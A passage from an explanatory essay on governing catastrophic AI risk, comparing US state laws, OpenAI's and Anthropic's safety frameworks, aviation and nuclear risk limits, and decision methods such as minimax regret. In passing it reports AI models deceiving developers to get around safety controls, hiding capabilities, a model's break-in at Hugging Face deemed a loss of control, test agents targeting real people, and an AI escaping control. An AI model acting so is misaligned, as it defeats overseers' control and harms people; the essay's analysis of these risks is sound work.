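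The penalties are low for companies of this size. The amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million, and a later one at most $3 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a thousandth of the damage that would count as a catastrophe.

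Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An incident counts if a developer loses control of a model and anyone dies or is hurt. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

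The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify under this definition. Nobody reported a death or an injury, so it would probably have to qualify as deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skills was designed to provoke deception. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

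### How companies choose which dangers to track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets five conditions for tracking a danger:

- Somebody can describe a plausible path from the model's abilities to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure those abilities.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not already cause the harm with existing tools.
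- The harm would happen at once or be impossible to undo.

The three areas that met these conditions were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Only the first condition concerns likelihood, and a describable path is enough to satisfy it. The framework's scenarios are therefore similar to the British government's reasonable worst cases, which also have to be plausible but need not be probable.

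The condition that OpenAI must be able to measure an ability can exclude serious dangers that nobody has a test for. OpenAI put some of the harder cases, such as models that hide what they can do, on a separate list for research.

For the dangers OpenAI tracks, a model's capability triggers action. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and must then have safeguards in place before release. It rates a model "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes, and must then have safeguards in place during development too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the break-in.

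Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also contains capability thresholds, including one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the remaining risk is low, which brings the policy closer to an estimate of probability than OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits its assessment of the danger from misaligned models into separate claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have one.

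Readers could interpret these phrases very differently. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a hidden misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the phrases mean 0.1% and 75%, the chance is 0.025%, which is 80 times lower. Both figures are above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but few people would respond to them in the same way. Still, dividing the argument into claims lets critics see which one they disagree with.

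Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic had changed both of the thresholds above since its previous report. Such changes can be sensible if a threshold measures the wrong thing, but they can also let a company release a model it already wants to release. California's law doesn't prevent this, though large developers must publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. In November 2026, Anthropic activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

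### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI and Anthropic have each treated a model as dangerous before showing that it was. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks, with the safeguards meant for models with High biological capability. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. Two months earlier, Anthropic had added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make weapons.

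OpenAI did the same at the next level in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it had concluded by 1 September that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

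In these launch decisions, the company takes precautions until it has evidence that a model is safe, rather than waiting for evidence that it is dangerous. This reverses the usual burden of proof and follows Price's rule that less proof of danger is needed as the stakes rise.

So far the results are mixed. The suspicion about Astra proved right within weeks. In biology, the trial with novices was inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether the precaution was necessary. The burden of a mistaken precaution also varies. Extra checks on questions about viruses inconvenience some biologists, while OpenAI's new monitoring after the break-in adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin.

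### How much evidence should a rule need?

A company can take precautions based on a suspicion because it mostly restricts itself. Researchers disagree about how much evidence legislators should have before restricting other people.

Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that credible evidence should guide AI rules. They wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. The trial with novices was designed to measure this added risk. Without evidence of marginal risk, a government might restrict a chatbot for giving out information that anyone can find in a library.

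They did not want governments to wait for evidence to appear. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more transparency from developers, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads people to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose. Researchers can also more readily study harms that have happened before and are easy to measure, so the published evidence favours likely-case arguments even when the unprecedented dangers are larger. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for decades.

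The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues concluded that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules, many of them about documentation and disclosure. California's law includes some rules of this kind. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the law was an attempt to enact the advice of a state working group, which had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Bommasani was one of the lead writers of that group's report.

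They differ mainly over what governments should do before the evidence arrives. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, called this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence could leave governments too little time to respond to a sudden advance in AI.

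Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that the danger it would prevent is real. If a government waits a year for better evidence, it saves $1 billion but accepts a 10% chance of whatever damage happens in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper on average if that damage would be less than $10 billion. It is therefore reasonable for people who expect the harms of AI to grow slowly and show up in incident reports, but not for those who expect a sudden or irreversible disaster.

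A strict standard of evidence also works less well for more severe dangers. A government can learn from the first thousand cases of AI-assisted fraud and still prevent most of the rest. To prevent human extinction, it would have to act before the first case, on weaker evidence such as laboratory tests or smaller incidents. The American environmental rule of 1986 accepted such evidence for catastrophes as long as it was credible and scientific.

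### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

In some older industries, regulators state how much risk is too much. American and European rules for large airliners require any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of less than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

Regulators derived this number from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic and divided the limit equally among them.

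For nuclear power, the NRC uses a guideline of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Rasmussen's 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 would have met it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The American state laws on AI use almost the same number of deaths but set no limit on how often such an accident can be expected.

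Numerical limits do not protect people from a danger that engineers have misjudged. Boeing's engineers judged that unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software would be less than catastrophic because they expected pilots to correct it. The one-in-a-billion limit did not apply, so the software was not held to it, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

AI developers lack most of what aviation regulators used to set their limit. They have no long accident record, no agreed list of catastrophic failures and no reliable failure rates for a model's parts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes making structured safety arguments before frontier training continues, but says these are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

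*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is true, but it is no reason to do without a limit on risk. An airliner's risk also depends on its designers' choices, and the limit is meant to make them keep changing the design until the risk is low enough.

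In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested, as a compromise, that companies should state how much risk is too much and use that figure to decide which capabilities are dangerous. When making decisions about particular models, companies should rely mainly on the capabilities, because they can measure these more reliably than the risk.

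Connecting the two requires estimating how much a given capability adds to the risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, attempted this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers divided nine kinds of attack into steps, then had experts estimate how a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

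A simplified version shows how the parts combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 7.5 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $270 million. The loss nearly triples even though none of these factors increases by more than 50%.

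Such models are most credible for crimes that already happen often, because researchers can compare the starting figures with police and insurance records. For loss of control, every number would have to come from judgment. Chin observes that AI risk modelling generally emphasises numbers less than risk modelling in other fields does, and instead maps how a capability leads to an event and then to harm.

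Even if legislators adopted a numerical limit, people would still disagree about whether AI exceeded it. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in about five years, or nearly 5% a year. That is more than 200 times the British limit, although the panel was considering much larger disasters. Sceptics would give a far lower figure, and no regulator has the accident data to show who is right. With a limit, both sides would at least have to defend a number, which none of the AI rules in the table requires.

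| Text | Harms covered | Severity threshold | Probability standard | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Harms to health, safety and rights | No number | None, but exemptions where there is no significant risk | What people use the system for |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk, with the Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and others | "Significant impact" | "Reasonably foreseeable", then an estimate in words or numbers | Training above 10^25 calculations, then capability tiers |
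| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Help with weapons, autonomous crimes and cyberattacks, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Training above 10^26 calculations; revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A plausible path to harm | High or Critical capability, proven or suspected |
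| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Misalignment, automated AI research, biological and chemical weapons, among others | "Catastrophic" harm | Words such as "very unlikely" | Capability thresholds, with regular risk reports |
| Airliner safety rules, for comparison | Failures of an aircraft's systems | Failures that would be catastrophic for the aircraft | Below about 1 in a billion per flight hour | Estimated probability |

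## Which measures make sense on either basis?

People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe can still agree on a policy if it is the best or nearly the best option under each of their estimates. Robust decision-making is a method for finding such policies. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

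Lempert and colleagues start with several policies, simulate each one in many plausible futures, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They ask only afterwards whether those conditions are likely enough to change the choice, whereas analysts usually settle the probabilities first and then calculate which policy is best. Lempert and colleagues also use the results to improve the policies, for instance by adding a measure that takes effect only if a warning sign appears.

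### Three policies and two worlds

In an invented example, a government doesn't know whether it is in a mild world, where AI causes only moderate harm, or a severe one, where AI could cause a catastrophe. It can keep its ordinary rules, add monitoring or halt development. The losses, in arbitrary units, include the harm from AI and the burden of the policy itself.

| Policy | Loss in the mild world | Loss in the severe world | Largest regret |
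|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 10 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Added monitoring | 12 | 600 | 500 |
| Halt | 40 | 100 | 30 |

The loss under monitoring is 2 higher than under ordinary rules in the mild world and 400 lower in the severe one. If p is the probability of the severe world, the two policies have the same expected loss when 2 × (1 − p) = 400 × p, which gives a p of about 0.5%. The loss under a halt is 28 higher than under monitoring in the mild world and 500 lower in the severe one, so their expected losses are equal when p is 28 ÷ 528, or about 5.3%. Ordinary rules are therefore best when p is below 0.5%, monitoring is best from 0.5% to 5.3%, and a halt is best above that.

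The government therefore needs to know only which band the probability falls in. Near a boundary, mistaking one band for the next matters little, because the policies on either side have almost the same expected loss.

The table below treats three estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI as if they were the probability of the severe world. Two are medians from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts. The third is 10%, the lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate.

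| Expected loss | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 13.8 | 39.7 | 109.0 |
| Added monitoring | 14.2 | 29.6 | 70.8 |
| Halt | 40.2 | 41.8 | 46.0 |

If the government considers only the first two estimates, monitoring is a robust policy because it is never more than 0.5 worse than the best policy, while ordinary rules can be 10 worse and a halt 26 worse. If the government also considers 10% plausible, monitoring can be 25 worse than the best policy and is no longer clearly more robust than a halt.

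The assumed losses matter as much as the probability. Suppose a halt in one country mostly moved development to others, so that the loss in the severe world was 500 instead of 100. A halt would then be best only if the risk were above about 22%, so someone who put it at 1% and someone who put it at 10% would both choose monitoring. If the new developers were so careless that the loss rose to 700, a halt would be worse than monitoring in both worlds, whatever the probability.

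### Choosing without a probability

A policy's regret in a given world is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have produced there. Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, and it uses no probabilities. In the example it selects the halt, whose largest regret is 30.

Maximin also selects the halt, but minimax regret is more sensitive to losses from needless caution. If a halt led to a loss of 550 in the mild world, its regret there would be 540, and minimax regret would select monitoring. Maximin would still select the halt, because 550 is less than the 600 that monitoring could lose.

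Like maximin, minimax regret would select the original halt no matter how improbable the severe world was. The choice also depends on which worlds the analyst includes. An analyst who left out the severe world would calculate no regret for ordinary rules, so excluding a scenario amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

### The case for resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI because they distrust the probabilities and consider the consequences of AI policies just as uncertain. They therefore prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

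Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They therefore think the main dangers come from what people do with AI, including crime, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence will want to limit AI development to a few closely watched developers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this would worsen the dangers they consider more likely. For this reason, they doubt that the two sides can simply compromise.

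Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from. In phishing, for example, criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Improving spam filters, browsers and staff training makes more sense than restricting the model, because these measures also stop thieves who write their own emails.

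Narayanan and Kapoor describe many resilience measures as "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They treat other measures, such as encouraging open models and competition between developers, separately because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still advise governments to pursue these measures, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

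A strict "no regret" rule can also exclude measures that protect against catastrophe in exchange for a small loss. The monitoring in the example raises the loss in the mild world from 10 to 12, so a government that accepted only measures that add no loss there would reject it. Yet monitoring has the lowest expected loss at any probability from 0.5% to 5.3%.

Some people with very different expectations of AI support many of the same measures. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Members of the group and their critics wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in which they agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that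 AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology, but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because an unusually powerful technology makes strong defences more urgent.

Despite this agreement, little has been done. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that resilience is hard to organise, because legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies have to improve their own defences. A government can restrict a handful of AI companies much more easily, so it may choose restrictions even where resilience would work better.

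### How much each measure depends on the worst case

One way to sort real proposals is to ask whether somebody who gave an AI catastrophe no chance at all would still want them.

Such a person could easily support incident reporting, because reports of fraud or faulty medical advice help people prevent more of it. Reporting takes staff time, and a company that reports a failure may give evidence to people who want to sue it. The strongest objection is that companies may not report their worst failures, which would make the record misleading. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European reporting duty has important limits and that serious incidents could escape it. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially and usually waiving penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

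Basic security also makes sense without the risk of a catastrophe, since companies want to protect their trade secrets and their customers' data. Keeping out a determined foreign government is far more expensive. Researchers might also have to work on isolated computers and give up easy access to their own models, which would slow them down. These stronger measures are worthwhile mainly if a stolen model could do enormous damage. The strongest objection to them is that a thief might soon get the same capability anyway, since openly available models are, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only months behind the best closed ones.

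Outside testing can reveal everyday faults as well as dangerous abilities. It delays releases and requires companies to share secrets. It can also harm outsiders, as happened when agents in AISI tests targeted real people. The main objection is that a model can pass and still be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI systems to remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, so a good result could give people too much confidence.

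DNA synthesis screening is harder to classify. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening guards against a rare catastrophe, an engineered epidemic, but the case for it doesn't depend on AI, because somebody could attempt such an attack without AI. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought that mandatory screening, combined with safeguards on AI models, would reduce the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4% if models gained the abilities they were asked about. Since the study counted only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction would mean at least 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year.

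Screening takes companies time and money, and false alarms delay legitimate research. A more serious problem is that a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen. Buyers may also be able to disguise an order. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The software's makers improved it, but it still missed some of these proteins.

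The argument for limiting open model weights depends much more on the worst case. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and remove its safeguards. If there were no serious danger, the limits would mainly reduce competition and deprive outside researchers of models to study. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if thousands of products relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. They also argue that the limits would soon fail, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Supporters can answer that even a few months' delay would help if defenders used the time to repair vulnerable systems.

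The argument for a pause depends almost entirely on the worst case. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks human extinction from AI could be more likely than not. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems because he believes other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A ban would delay whatever benefits those systems might bring, possibly including new medicines.

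The strongest objection to a ban concerns enforcement. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues that strict controls would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inspectors can track enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. That slightly overstates the difference, since training the largest models requires advanced chips that only a few companies can make. But a ban that relied on controlling chips would become harder to enforce as developers learned to train powerful models with less computing power.

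### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience requires that people survive the harm and can recover from it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Krueger calls other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct."

Good defences might still prevent an incident from becoming irreversible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a less obvious way they could help. To stop an AI system that had escaped control, a government might have to shut down critical infrastructure, such as communications networks. If hospitals and food suppliers could manage without it for a week, leaders would be more willing to order the shutdown in time.

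The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary defences would be enough against a superintelligence. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it compares them to precautions that protect people from common hackers but not from a foreign intelligence service. A spy agency also has to make sure its own staff are loyal, and the group thinks developers will likewise have to build systems that do not want to harm people. It accepts that controls could provide valuable time while AI is still close to human ability.

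### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a natural area when the decision is irreversible, for example by building a dam that would flood a valley. If people preserve the valley this year, they can still flood it next year, but they cannot undo the flooding. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, keeping the choice open is worth something in itself. Comparing only the expected benefits of building now and never building leaves out that value.

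The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and publishing it brings a benefit of 20 if it is harmless and a loss of 300 if it is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300, or 4, which is better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 20 to 15, waiting is worth 0.95 × 15, or about 14, because the developer will publish the model only if it is harmless.

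If the year brought no information, publishing afterwards would have an expected value of −0.75, so the developer would do better to publish now. But with tests that never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worthwhile even if they detected only a third of dangerous models.

Publishing a model's weights limits later options because nobody can recall every copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that spreading models that can assist AI research also makes a later pause harder, because more groups would have to agree to it.

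A halt can close options too. Skilled teams may break up, and researchers may lose the chance to study the systems they are worried about. Deaths from diseases that AI might have helped cure are also irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments would keep and expand any emergency powers they gained over AI. Their own example of encryption gives some reason for hope, because courts and later administrations eventually removed most of the US government's restrictions on encryption software. A halt is therefore usually easier to reverse than publication, though reversing it could take years.

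Waiting for evidence of a danger helps only if the evidence arrives in time. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might show that its true probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which left seven years to take further measurements, and those settled the matter. The AI Futures Project prefers the example of Covid-19 in early 2020. Some people then considered a pandemic too speculative to prepare for because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it, and by the time there was proof, it was too late to contain the virus.

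LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for keeping a broad range of responses available, because AI could transform society within ten years and nobody knows what form its risks will take. A government that wants to be able to order a halt later has to prepare now, for instance by learning where the largest models are trained and deciding what evidence would justify stopping.

Preparation of this kind can make monitoring much more valuable. In the three-policy example, monitoring alone reduces the loss in the severe world to 600. Suppose that half the time it also gives warning early enough for a halt to limit the loss to 100. The average loss in the severe world is then 350, and monitoring is the best policy when the probability of that world is between about 0.3% and 10%, instead of between 0.5% and 5.3%. But somebody has to act on the warning, which OpenAI failed to do before the break-in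 at Hugging Face.
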